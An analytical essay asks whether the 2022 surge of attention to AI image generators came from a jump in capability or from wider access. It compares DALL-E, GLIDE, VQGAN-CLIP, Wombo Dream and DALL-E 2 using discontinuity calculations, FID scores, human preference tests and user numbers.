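# Public reactions to AI art in 2022 and the measured progress of image generators

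## Capability, access and attention: what a sudden jump would mean

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2024) mentions one from 2016 that produced a "green school bus" measuring 32 by 32 pixels. Several generators became widely known within a few months in 2022, and many people concluded that computers had suddenly learned to make pictures from words. They may have been right, or the ability may have grown over the previous year in models that almost nobody could use, in which case 2022 mainly changed who could see it. Most of the evidence comes from seven systems.

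- January 2021: DALL-E, which the American laboratory OpenAI presented with sample pictures in OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021).
- April 2021: VQGAN-CLIP, a method that Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, say has been public since that month.
- December 2021: GLIDE, an OpenAI model that Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, described.
- April 2022: DALL-E 2, which OpenAI opened to 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, according to a chronology from OpenAI (2022).
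- June 2022: Craiyon, then still under the name DALL-E mini, whose spread Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet crazes, records.
- July 2022: Midjourney, whose open beta test The Decoder's *Midjourney* reported.
- August 2022: Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released on the 22nd, as Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, noted a week later.

The list mixes papers, beta tests and a craze, which are different kinds of events. Capability means what a system can produce under stated conditions, whether or not the public can use it. For each caption in its 2021 announcement, OpenAI had DALL-E make 512 pictures, ranked them with CLIP (its January 2021 model that scores how well an image matches a text) and showed the best 32. Somebody who got only one picture per prompt would have seen worse results.

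Access means who can use a system, what it costs them, how fast it runs and how much skill it takes. In July 2022, new DALL-E 2 users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 each month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). Midjourney gave testers 25 free prompts, then charged $10 a month for 200. Testers had to type their prompts as commands in the chat service Discord. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion, but running it at home took a powerful graphics card. Attention means how much people search for, post about or report on a system.

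Each of these can jump while the others stay put. Human judges preferred GLIDE's pictures to DALL-E's in December 2021, yet OpenAI released only a smaller version of GLIDE, so capability rose and access to the best model did not. Access rose without a new model in July 2022, when OpenAI began to invite a million people from its waiting list to DALL-E 2, by then three months old. Attention can also run ahead of access. Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022), a radio station's report from the day those invitations began, recalls that DALL-E "dazzled the internet" when OpenAI unveiled it "earlier this year". At the unveiling 200 outsiders could use it. (The report also places the unveiling of "DALL-E" in 2022, a year after the first model of that name.)

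### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence relevant to the future of AI, defines a sudden jump, or discontinuity, as a step on some measure that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes calculating the size of a discontinuity by collecting the record values, deciding what the trend was before the new point, converting the new step into years at that earlier rate, and subtracting the years that actually passed.

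Discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose the best generator of 2010 drew 10 per cent of a fixed set of prompts correctly and the best of 2018 drew 18 per cent, a trend of one percentage point a year. In 2020 a new generator draws 50 per cent correctly. The gain of 32 points would have taken 32 years at the old rate but took only two, so the discontinuity is 30 years. If the new generator had scored 21 per cent, the discontinuity would be one year, and few people would call that a jump.

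AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from a well-formed trend. An unexpected value is less surprising when the earlier points are few or scattered. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) counts ten events that produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century on at least one measure, and 53 that produced smaller or less robust ones. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, which represented roughly seven thousand years of progress in energy per weight of explosive. The counts come from 38 trends that the researchers picked because they looked likely to contain jumps, so they are weak evidence of how common jumps are in general, and AI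 Impacts offers them as a loose upper bound.

Two of the trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years. They track the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in a yearly image-recognition contest, which the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. Many researchers remember AlexNet as the moment their field changed, which suggests that informed people can feel a rupture when the measured progress is fairly modest. However, the comparison rests on only two earlier years of contest data.

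Whether progress looks sudden depends on the measure. For the cotton gin, AI Impacts lists cotton ginned per minute "under perfect laboratory conditions", cotton ginned per day by users, and the number of gins in use, among others. The first is close to capability and the other two to access, and an invention can improve suddenly on one measure and gradually on another. Steady progress can also produce a sudden jump when it reaches a threshold. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for years after 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a plane first made the trip nonstop. AI Impacts puts the resulting jump in the speed of carrying a military payload across at 351 years of progress at the previous rate. The argument that image generators crossed a threshold of usefulness has the same form, with the pictures improving gradually until they were good enough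 that people wanted them.

### Two ways of scoring pictures

Measuring a jump in image generation requires a score with past results to compare against. Researchers have most often reported the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A neural network called Inception V3, trained to classify photographs from a large collection named ImageNet, turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features. Each set then has an average feature list μ and a table Σ of how the features vary together. FID is the distance between the two bell-shaped distributions that these describe: FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½), where Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal. Identical sets score 0, and lower is better. The main weakness of FID is that it can improve when the pictures don't. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) found in *The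 Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that the features are so close to ImageNet's categories that matching the mix of categories in the two sets lowers FID substantially with no gain in quality. In one of their cases, two generators tied on FID, but one did worse in human judgement. FID also doesn't use captions, so a generator that swapped the pictures for "a red bus" and "a bowl of soup" would keep its score.

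A human preference test asks people instead. Nichol and colleagues showed judges two images at a time and asked which looked more photorealistic or, in a separate round, which better matched a caption. If a judge saw no real difference, each model got half a win. The team collected 1,000 comparisons for each question. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) calls human preference data from crowds of online workers the most reliable evaluation available. But these tests yield only relative results, which is a serious weakness for measuring progress. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) point out that an image can win because it is good or because its rival is bad, and they conclude that comparison over time from such tests is "almost infeasible".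 Human evaluations are also poorly reported. Of the 37 papers they surveyed, 20 included one, four of those disclosed how many ratings each sample received, and none reported how far the judges agreed with one another.

Overlapping tests could in principle link old models to new ones, if somebody can still run the old models. Crowson and colleagues asked to study DALL-E and GLIDE and were refused, so closed access limited what outsiders could measure as well as what images they could generate.

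FID scores go back further, but the way they were measured changed in 2021. Researchers usually compute FID on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Older generators had trained on that collection, and their scores in the table Nichol and colleagues compiled range from 35.49 for a 2017 system to 8.12 for LAFITE, a 2021 system. DALL-E's makers tested it zero-shot, meaning on a dataset it had not been trained on, and *ImageReward* (2023) traces the later practice of testing on MS-COCO to DALL-E's example. The two kinds of score are not comparable, since LAFITE gets 8.12 with training on MS-COCO and 26.94 without. The table's zero-shot scores are all for systems from 2021, so the comparable record covers only about a year before DALL-E 2.

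AI Impacts' method is unreliable on a record that short. It needs at least two earlier points, and two points fix a trend only if both are accurate. In the invented accuracy test, the scores were 20 in January, 31 in December and 50 the following April. The early rate is one point a month, so the last step represents nineteen months of progress in four months, a discontinuity of fifteen months. If the December score should have been 26, the discontinuity becomes forty months; if 36, less than six. At the original rate, a ten-year discontinuity would have required the April system to gain 124 points on a scale that stops at 100. FID has a similar limit at zero. In a field that already moves fast, a ten-year discontinuity may not fit on the scale, so its absence is weak evidence against the claim that 2022 brought a real jump, though a calculation based on two points doesn't support that claim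 much either.

### Two explanations of 2022

The size of the step can't settle the matter alone, so the order of events also matters. A visibility shock is a surge of attention that comes from people first seeing or using an ability that already existed. On this explanation, the ability grew during 2021 and people discovered it when image generators opened to the public in 2022. Oppenlaender offers some support for this. He attributes much of the rapid technical progress after January 2021 to OpenAI's release of the CLIP weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which hobbyists and researchers could build on. He also credits notebooks, web pages where visitors run code someone else has prepared, with opening digital art-making to anybody.

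A capability shock is a surge of attention caused by a sudden rise in what the best systems can do. In *Synthetic futures*, Goodwin (2022) wrote in October 2022 of a "sudden leap in fidelity" and attributed it to advances in deep learning. This is good evidence of how the year looked to someone making AI art. It is weaker evidence of a leap, because diffusion models (which make an image by removing noise from it step by step) had superseded one of the two techniques he names, the generative adversarial network. The timing of public interest is a better argument for a capability shock. VQGAN-CLIP was open to anyone from April 2021, so if access were enough, the surge of interest should have come sooner than 2022. Defenders of the visibility explanation can answer that using a notebook still takes some skill, and that skill is part of access. But Oppenlaender describes the notebooks as having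 a low barrier of entry, which weakens this answer.

The predictions differ most clearly when the best model is not the most open one. If 2022 was a visibility shock, a weaker generator that everyone can try should attract more attention than a better one that few can use. If it was a capability shock, attention should surge when the best model's pictures first appear, regardless of who can use it, and inferior systems should get little attention however easy they are to access. If a threshold of usefulness explains the reaction, there should be little interest in any system below the threshold and a great deal in every accessible system above it, whether or not it is the best.

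The definition of a visibility shock is hard to apply here because it depends on the word "seeing". Very few people could use DALL-E 2 in April 2022, but a great many could look at its output, so the excitement that spring is compatible with both explanations. The visibility explanation must also account for why the sample pictures of January 2021, which were just as public, did not cause similar excitement.

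The effects of capability and access are also hard to separate in the summer of 2022, because both changed at about the same time. The Decoder ranked DALL-E 2 ahead of all its rivals "by a wide margin" in the same month that OpenAI began admitting a million people. Midjourney opened its beta and introduced a new version of its image algorithm together, and Stable Diffusion was new and downloadable in the same week. Both explanations predict a surge in each case. June is more useful because the weaker model, Craiyon, was easier to access. It ran in a web demo that had been "unleashed to the masses", in the words of *Stable Diffusion Gets Public Release*, a post by the software company Weights & Biases, while OpenAI was letting 1,000 people a week into DALL-E 2. Even so, searches from that month are ambiguous, because a person who searched for "DALL-E" may have wanted either model.

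## DALL-E, GLIDE and VQGAN-CLIP: who could make images from text in 2021

Anyone with a Google account could turn text into pictures in a browser from April 2021, and anyone with a phone could do so from November. OpenAI had two generators that year, DALL-E and GLIDE, but did not release the full version of either. This complicates the visibility explanation, which would be simplest if only a few laboratories could turn text into pictures before 2022. Whether any generator was widely usable before then depends on which generator is meant and how good its pictures had to be.

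### DALL-E: samples to look at and nothing to run

OpenAI announced DALL-E in a web post on 5 January 2021. The model is a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, and has 12 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns). GPT-3 continues a sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text. For DALL-E, OpenAI put a caption of up to 256 tokens and a picture encoded as 1,024 tokens into one sequence, and trained the network to predict each token from the ones before it. If the sequence contains only a caption, the network continues it with a picture.

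The picture tokens come from a separate network, a discrete variational autoencoder (dVAE). Its encoder reduces a 256×256-pixel picture to a 32×32 grid of codes, each from a list of 8,192, and its decoder rebuilds a picture from the codes. This compression loses fine detail, so DALL-E's pictures are blurry.

OpenAI published a description of the method and interactive displays where readers could browse hundreds of pictures, but only for captions that OpenAI had already run. It later released code, but only for the dVAE, which compresses a photograph into codes and rebuilds it. OpenAI states in the accompanying notes that the transformer, the part that makes pictures from text, "is not part of this code release", so people who downloaded the package could not make a picture from a sentence. In the announcement, OpenAI gave no reason for withholding this ability and wrote only that it planned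 to study how such models affect jobs, how biased their output is and what ethical problems they raise in the longer term.

OpenAI was fairly frank in the announcement about DALL-E's failures. One test caption described a hedgehog with a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green pants, so DALL-E had to match four colours to four pieces of clothing. OpenAI reported that the success rate fell sharply as the number of objects grew, and that rewording a caption without changing its meaning often produced no correct pictures. According to its notes on the individual displays, repeating the caption made the results more consistent, and adding "professional high quality" before the word "illustration" sometimes did too. The pictures that impressed people in January 2021 therefore showed what DALL-E could do for a user who knew how to phrase a request and could discard 480 of 512 attempts.

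### GLIDE's lead over DALL-E

GLIDE, a diffusion model, followed in December. Nichol and colleagues trained one network with 3.5 billion parameters to generate images at 64 by 64 pixels and a second with 1.5 billion to enlarge them to 256 by 256. They used the same training data as DALL-E and roughly the same amount of computing.

Much of GLIDE's quality comes from a technique called classifier-free guidance. At every step GLIDE estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the caption and once with a blank in its place, and then exaggerates the difference:

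Estimate used = blank estimate + s × (caption estimate − blank estimate)

If s is 1, the blank estimate cancels out and the caption has its ordinary influence. A higher s pushes the picture further towards the caption and makes the results less varied. The team set s to 3 for its human comparisons of guidance methods. To measure the effect of guidance, they also had people compare a large and a small GLIDE, each with and without it. Guidance improved the ratings more than making the model about ten times larger did. GLIDE used no more data or computing than DALL-E, so its advance came mostly from its method.

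The team measured that advance with a human preference test. Part of the test favoured DALL-E, because it made many pictures for each caption and the judges saw only the one with the highest CLIP score, while for GLIDE they saw the first picture it made. DALL-E's sample pictures in the paper were each the best of 256 by this score. The table gives the share of comparisons that GLIDE won, with DALL-E at the randomness setting where DALL-E did better.

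| What the judges compared | Realism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE against a single attempt by DALL-E | 84% | 80% |
| GLIDE against DALL-E's best attempt by CLIP score | 87% | 69% |
| The same, with GLIDE's pictures passed through DALL-E's decoder | 66% | 61% |

Selecting DALL-E's images by CLIP score improved their match to the caption but not their realism. A person who got one picture from each model would have found a wider gap in caption match than the usual figure of 69 per cent suggests. Each figure is based on 1,000 comparisons, so chance could move it by up to about three points.

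The last row of the table is a control. GLIDE's pictures were sharper than DALL-E's, which were blurred by the dVAE's decoder, and judges might have preferred them only for that reason. So the team ran GLIDE's pictures through the same dVAE to give both sets the same blur. GLIDE's lead over the 50 per cent expected in an even contest fell from 37 points to 16 for realism, and from 19 to 11 for caption match. Sharpness therefore accounts for more than half of the realism lead, but it can't explain the remainder. People still found GLIDE's scenes more believable and closer to the caption, even when DALL-E's pictures were chosen from many attempts. Because sharpness also makes a picture better, the original 87 per cent is still the fairer measure of how much more realistic GLIDE's pictures looked.

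The FID scores that Nichol and colleagues compiled point the same way. In zero-shot tests DALL-E scored about 28, LAFITE 26.94 and GLIDE 12.24. Taken at face value, the scores show a discontinuity. The best score improved by about one point in the ten months between DALL-E and LAFITE, in November 2021, and then by 14.7 points in about a month. At the earlier rate those 14.7 points would have taken eleven and a half years, more than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. But the calculation depends on DALL-E's rounded score. If the exact score was 29, the jump shrinks to six years, and if it was 27.5, the jump grows to almost twenty-two. LAFITE was also designed for a different purpose, training without captions, so its score and DALL-E's hardly form a trend. One can safely say only that the best published score more than halved within a year.

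All this supports both the view that a large gain took place in 2021 where the public couldn't use it and the opposing view that the gain was real and fast. The two are compatible, because capability can rise suddenly in private and cause a surge of attention only when people gain access. If the GLIDE results are right, image generators improved considerably between the first DALL-E and 2022. But OpenAI's staff built both models and ran the comparison, and nobody outside the company could repeat it.

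The hidden period was also short. When OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2 in April 2022, DALL-E had existed for fifteen months, but GLIDE had been public knowledge for only four months. The closer GLIDE came to DALL-E 2, the more of April's advance had already happened by December 2021.

### The GLIDE that OpenAI released

Nichol and colleagues withheld the 3.5-billion-parameter model because releasing it without safeguards, they wrote, would "significantly reduce the skills required to create convincing disinformation or Deepfakes" (realistic fake pictures of real people). They instead released a 300-million-parameter model and its code. To train it, they gathered several hundred million pictures from the internet and used automatic filters to remove those that showed people, along with many violent images and two hate symbols, the swastika and the Confederate flag.

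The released model was worse in at least two ways. First, it was smaller. The team's own ratings imply that people would prefer the large model's pictures to those of a 300-million-parameter version about 65 per cent of the time for realism and 60 per cent for caption match. That small version had trained on the unfiltered data, so the gap between the full model and the released one was probably wider. Second, the released model could not produce recognisable humans, even when the team wrote prompts for that purpose.

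For some prompts, the public already had a better tool than OpenAI's filtered model. Nichol and colleagues combined that model with a free program by Katherine Crowson, an artist and programmer, which used CLIP to steer a diffusion model. The combination produced some face-like objects for the prompt "a happy person". Crowson's program often gave more recognisable results with an ordinary public model. By December 2021, OpenAI had the most realistic generator in the comparison, but the best tools that outsiders could run came from elsewhere.

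### VQGAN-CLIP: a generator from spare parts

Crowson had also devised VQGAN-CLIP, the method that people outside the laboratories mostly used in 2021. It combines two networks that other researchers had already trained. VQGAN, which takes no text, stores a picture as a grid of numbers and can turn any such grid back into a picture. CLIP measures how well a picture fits a sentence. Crowson and colleagues used CLIP's scores to adjust the grid repeatedly, so that VQGAN's picture fit the text better.

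1. The program starts with a picture of random pixels.
2. It makes many altered copies of the picture, some cropped, some mirrored or tilted, some with shifted colours or added noise.
3. CLIP converts each copy and the prompt into lists of numbers. The program calculates the distance between each copy's list and the prompt's, and takes the average. This average is the loss, and a lower loss means a better match by CLIP's measure.
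4. The program works out how a small change to each number in z would change the loss. This set of slopes is the gradient. It then moves every number a little way in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. VQGAN draws the picture again from the new z, and the program goes back to step 2. Crowson and colleagues ran 400 such rounds for each picture in their experiments.

The program averages the gradient over many versions of the picture because the gradient from a single one is erratic. It also adds a penalty to the loss, α × (1/N) × Σz², where N is the number of values in z and α sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps the values small unless larger ones help the picture match the prompt, and Crowson and colleagues found that it removed patches of unwanted texture. To edit an existing picture, a user starts the loop from that picture instead of random pixels.

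Neither network is trained during this process, which is why people without a large budget could build a generator. Crowson and colleagues report that the small, released GLIDE took 19,200 hours to train on a V100, a powerful graphics card, while their own method required no training. However, VQGAN-CLIP was slower to make each picture, taking 188 seconds on a V100 compared with just under 10 for the released GLIDE.

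Anyone with a browser and a Google account could run VQGAN-CLIP. Google's Colab service runs notebooks on its own machines and lends the user a graphics card. Crowson and colleagues kept the program's memory use below 11 gigabytes so that it would fit on a K80, the largest card a free account could easily get. They wrote that the whole process takes less than three minutes in Colab, but their own timings were 935 seconds, or nearly 16 minutes, on a K80 and just over three minutes on the faster V100. At that speed, trying ten wordings of an idea on a K80 would take more than two and a half hours.

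The wording of a prompt strongly affected the picture. Willison (2021), in the July post *The art of asking nicely*, described experiments by Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness. Shane asked for "a herd of sheep grazing on a lush green hillside" and found that adding "amazing awesome and epic" improved the picture. The addition that helped most was "ultra high definition free desktop wallpaper". Crowson and colleagues observed that their users also preferred repeatedly rewriting prompts to changing the program. Many users also stopped the loop halfway, painted over parts of the unfinished picture and restarted the loop from there.

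This was a hobby for tinkerers, but not all of them were programmers. Crowson and colleagues noted that notebooks were popular with people who don't consider themselves computer scientists. They also described a bot that made VQGAN-CLIP pictures for free on the Discord server of EleutherAI, a group of volunteer AI researchers. Anyone with a Discord account could use it without seeing any code.

### How good the public method was

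OpenAI refused to let Crowson and colleagues study the full DALL-E and GLIDE. In a footnote, they objected that the only evidence for these models' existence or performance was the word of OpenAI's employees. They instead compared VQGAN-CLIP with two versions of the released GLIDE and with minDALL-E, an independent imitation of DALL-E with about a ninth of its parameters. People then rated how well each image matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5.

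| Generator | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| VQGAN-CLIP | 4.6 |
| Released GLIDE, steered by CLIP | 3.3 |
| minDALL-E | 2.7 |
| Released GLIDE, with classifier-free guidance | 2.3 |

VQGAN-CLIP came first on eleven of the twelve prompts, even though Crowson and colleagues used its first attempt and the best of five pictures from each rival. This is good evidence that the best method available to people outside OpenAI at the time came from outside the company, but poor evidence of how that method compared with OpenAI's private models. Crowson and colleagues nonetheless conclude, without qualification, that VQGAN-CLIP outperforms "DALL-E and GLIDE".

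The team wrote the prompts themselves and used only twelve. They say they didn't know in advance how the models would handle these prompts, but that they drew on their experience with such models. Many of the prompts in the paper specify a medium or a style, such as a charcoal drawing of a cathedral or a forest "in low poly" (the angular look of early computer graphics). VQGAN-CLIP was good at this, while the released GLIDE tended to produce photographic images. The raters were also told to rate a crude picture that matched the prompt above a fine one that didn't, which suits VQGAN-CLIP because each step of its method improves the match.

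The choice of prompts may reverse a ranking. Nichol and colleagues tested two ways of steering the full GLIDE on captions from MS-COCO's photographs, and people found that classifier-free guidance matched the captions better than steering by CLIP. Crowson and colleagues' raters found the opposite, by a full point out of five. The two comparisons used different prompts, but the models also differed in size and training data, so it's unclear which of these caused the reversal.

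The two teams also had different aims. Crowson and colleagues wrote that photorealism was not their main goal, whereas it was GLIDE's selling point. It's quite possible that in December 2021 the best generator for a photograph of a corgi was available only inside OpenAI and the best one for a surreal oil painting was free online.

VQGAN-CLIP could already imitate named artists, an ability that would matter a good deal in 2022. A user could type "an astronaut in the style of van Gogh" and get a background that recalled *The Starry Night*, or ask for "a painting by" a particular artist. Crowson and colleagues made six pictures with prompts of that kind, each naming a different artist, and submitted them to Google's reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures on the web. In all six cases the closest match was a real painting by the named artist. They admit that the pictures often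 lacked coherence, and the search doesn't measure the quality of an imitation, but the resemblance was strong enough for it to detect without the prompt.

They also invented titles for paintings that don't exist and tried them on all the generators. minDALL-E and the released GLIDE often missed the style, the subject or both. For a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo, minDALL-E produced an image of a white man. Most of the artists in these tests were long dead, but one, Julie Mehretu, was alive and working. So generators were already imitating living artists on request in 2021, and the weaker public method seems to have been better at it than the models OpenAI had released.

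### From notebooks to phones

By the second half of 2021, companies were selling the method to people who did not run code notebooks themselves. In October, NightCafe Creator (2021), an Australian website for AI art, announced a test version of VQGAN-CLIP. It reported more than 650,000 artworks on its platform, but that total includes works made with other techniques and dates back to the site's founding in November 2019. The number of images made from text is smaller and unknown.

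The Canadian company Wombo, already known for an app that made photographs sing, released Dream in November. The app, which also ran in a browser, made pictures from a few typed words and an art style chosen from a menu. *This AI app turns your words into striking (and less cursed) fan* (2021), an article on the technology news site TNW, described how fans had shared pictures of characters from films, games and comics within days of the launch. Wombo hadn't explained how Dream worked, but experts mentioned by TNW suspected that it used VQGAN-CLIP, and Crowson and colleagues later listed Wombo among the method's commercial users. *AI-powered artwork app* (2021), a short post on the data graphics blog FlowingData, was by someone who had tried Dream with the title of his dissertation.

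Interest spread beyond the English-speaking world. In January, Mosier (2022) reported in *Dream by Wombo is being used to create tons of AI-powered video* that Japanese gamers were using Dream for illustrations, and that Google searches in Japan had picked up in December and January. He described the pictures as abstract but said they still had the feel of the keyword.

There seems to be no reliable figure for how many people used Dream in 2021. In a February 2023 press release, WOMBO (2023) claimed 60 million downloads and 1.5 billion artworks, but these are the company's own totals and include all of 2022, when interest in every generator rose. Crowson and colleagues provide a better figure. Writing in 2022, about a year after VQGAN-CLIP became public, they counted more than a dozen commercial apps and reported over 10 million total uses of the method across a sample of them. Those uses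 could have come from ten million people trying it once or a few hundred thousand using it repeatedly, so the figure shows large-scale use but not how many people knew about the method.

Crowson and colleagues report that buyers had paid thousands of dollars for pictures that others had made with VQGAN-CLIP, and that such pictures had appeared on the covers of academic journals. People had also sold more than 500 as NFTs, certificates of digital ownership that were fashionable at the time, so some of the money may reflect that fashion. Still, sales before 2022 are hard to reconcile with the idea that no image generator crossed a threshold of usefulness until that year. If there was a threshold, it must have been different for different uses, since an atmospheric fantasy picture for a journal cover is much easier to make than a believable photograph.

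Some image generators were widely usable before 2022. In an essay from about January 2022, Morris, then a doctoral student at Cornell University, described notebooks for technically proficient people and websites and tools for everyone else. An early version of DALL-E mini, later renamed Craiyon, had also come out in 2021. But nobody outside OpenAI could use the full DALL-E or GLIDE, and even sympathetic reporters called the pictures from the publicly available generators abstract.

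If the visibility explanation is right, people must have discovered in 2022 that computers can make *realistic* pictures from words, or pictures that reliably show what one asked for. They can't have first discovered then that computers can make pictures from words at all, since millions of such pictures were already in circulation. GLIDE is the main evidence for this explanation, because it had moved a long way towards both realism and reliability by December 2021 and almost nobody had tried it. The spread of Dream that winter also fits, since Dream was a weaker generator that drew a crowd because it was open to the public. But without search or news figures for GLIDE from the same weeks, one can't say that Dream drew a larger crowd than GLIDE.

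Morris's essay also gives the other side some support. He thought most AI researchers would not have suspected that current tools could make such pictures, and that the pace of 2021 had surprised even very optimistic technologists. He was writing before DALL-E 2, about pictures from CLIP, DALL-E and related models, many of them made with tools anyone could try. If he was right, there was a real jump in 2021, and people who were paying attention could see it.

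### Is ease of use a capability?

Under the definitions used so far, access includes a generator's speed and the skill needed to use it. One could object that this biases the comparison toward the visibility explanation. If every improvement in ease of use counts as access, then some of the hardest engineering in the field counts in favor of that explanation.

This objection has some merit. The abstract of the published paper by Crowson and colleagues begins by complaining that making images this way "requires technical expertise to use, inhibiting adoption". Before CLIP, someone who wanted a particular picture from a generator might have to search through its settings by hand, so a program that accepts an ordinary sentence can do something those programs couldn't. OpenAI had a similar reason for withholding GLIDE. A skilled person with editing software could already fake a photograph in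 2021, but Nichol and colleagues worried that GLIDE would let unskilled people do it quickly, and they considered this serious enough to withhold the model.

Dream, by contrast, may have made image generation easier to use without making the generator more capable. If it did run on VQGAN-CLIP, the same basic method that required a notebook in April needed only a few taps on a phone in November, because a company had designed a menu and was running the computers.

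An image generator can become easier to use because its model improves or because its interface becomes simpler. Suppose an app takes one prompt and returns one picture, and its model changes from DALL-E to GLIDE. Users would notice immediately, because DALL-E often needed many attempts and careful wording, and people preferred GLIDE's first attempt to DALL-E's best. This is a rise in capability, since the model produces better pictures under the same conditions. If a menu replaces a notebook but the model stays the same, the pictures don't improve, so the change is one of access.

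Speed doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. On the free K80 card, the released GLIDE took about a minute and a half per picture, while VQGAN-CLIP took nearly 16 minutes. A user would experience the difference as convenience, but it came from how the two systems work, and a better interface could not have produced it. Likewise, if a later generator drew a good herd of sheep without the prompt mentioning desktop wallpaper, its makers had improved the model, and newcomers found it easier to use as a result.

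Ease of use can therefore be a capability when it comes from the model, so some of the 2022 surge should be credited to progress rather than access. But ease of use alone can't explain why the surge came in 2022. In November 2021, people could already type two words into Dream and choose a style, which was about as easy as using a generator has ever been, but the pictures they got back were abstract.

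## DALL-E 2: how large the step of April 2022 was

DALL-E 2 was the first of OpenAI's full image generators that the public could use, but the company took almost six months after the announcement to open it to everyone. If a leap in capability set off the excitement of 2022, it should be visible in a comparison of DALL-E 2 with GLIDE, while an effect of access should be visible in the user numbers.

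### From 200 outsiders to three million users

In February 2022 OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in the unreleased model. According to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI followed one of their main suggestions, which was to start with trusted users only. The report put the number of people with access at about 400, twice the 200 in OpenAI's own chronology. The difference is OpenAI's own employees, who made up half of the 400 according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*. The other half were ten creatives, a few researchers and 165 "company friends", who included board members and some Microsoft employees. Everyone else could apply on OpenAI's website.

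| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Pictures made |
|---|---|---|
| April | 200 outsiders, plus staff | no figure |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people each week | Over 3 million in total |
| 20 July | A million people from the waitlist, invited over several weeks | no figure |
| 28 September | Anyone who signed up; over 1.5 million users | Over 2 million a day |
| 3 November | Over 3 million users | Over 4 million a day |

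The May figures come from Jang (2022), *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, and the November figures from OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). The exact day in September comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022). OpenAI reported all the user counts itself and did not define "user", so the counts are more reliable for the order of magnitude than for the exact total.

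The July beta let in many more people but gave each of them fewer free images. Users could make 50 images a day during the research phase, Michigan Public reported, while the beta's free credits covered about 60 a month after the first month. OpenAI sold more credits for about three cents an image and gave users the right to sell their images, including those from the research phase.

DALL-E 2 had 1.5 million users in late September, ten weeks after its beta began. At a thousand people a week, OpenAI would have needed about 29 years to admit that many. By AI Impacts' formula, that is a jump of almost three decades in access. A company can produce such a jump whenever it likes by admitting more users, so the figure isn't comparable to a break in a long technological trend. But it does show how much access changed while the model stayed broadly the same.

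Limited access also affected what everyone else could see. The pictures that circulated in April and May came from a few hundred people, and Jang wrote that OpenAI had asked early users not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces. The public pictures therefore left out what would have been some of a realistic generator's most striking results.

### A new stage in front of GLIDE

DALL-E 2, described in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), is built around GLIDE, with a new network before it and another enlarger after it. CLIP converts captions and pictures into lists of numbers called embeddings. The new network, the prior, takes the caption and generates the embedding of a picture that would suit it. This embedding determines much of the content and style but leaves the details open. A second network, the decoder,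 is a diffusion model that makes a picture to fit the embedding. It has the same design and 3.5 billion parameters as GLIDE, modified to accept the embedding. Its picture measures 64 by 64 pixels, and two further networks enlarge this to 256 by 256, GLIDE's final size, and then to 1,024 by 1,024.

In symbols, with y for the caption, z for the embedding and x for the picture, the two stages multiply:

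P(x | y) = P(z | y) × P(x | z, y)

The prior supplies the first factor, and the decoder supplies the second. CLIP can also compute z from an existing picture, so a user can skip the prior, feed in a photograph and get "variations" with the same subject and style but different details. The decoder can also blend two pictures by working from points between their embeddings.

Ramesh and colleagues measured how much the prior contributes by training two small models, one with a prior and one whose decoder worked directly from CLIP's embedding of the caption. People preferred the model with the prior 57.0 per cent of the time for realism and 53.1 per cent for caption match, each plus or minus 3.1 points. The prior, the main new idea in DALL-E 2, therefore brought a modest gain in realism and a barely detectable one in caption match.

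### GLIDE against DALL-E 2

The most direct evidence on the size of the step is a human preference test in the same paper, which compared DALL-E 2 with the full GLIDE. For realism and caption match, Ramesh and colleagues followed the GLIDE paper's method, with pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. For diversity, judges saw two grids of sixteen pictures, one from each model and both made from the same caption, and chose the more varied grid. Judges could answer "Not sure" in every comparison. Each percentage rests on 1,000 comparisons, and the margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals. The team tested two versions of the prior, one that makes the embedding by diffusion and one that predicts it piece by piece, as the first DALL-E did with its pictures.

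| How often DALL-E 2 beat GLIDE | Realism | Caption match | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the diffusion prior | 48.9% ± 3.1 | 45.3% ± 3.0 | 70.5% ± 2.8 |
| With the piece-by-piece prior | 47.1% ± 3.1 | 41.1% ± 3.0 | 62.6% ± 3.0 |

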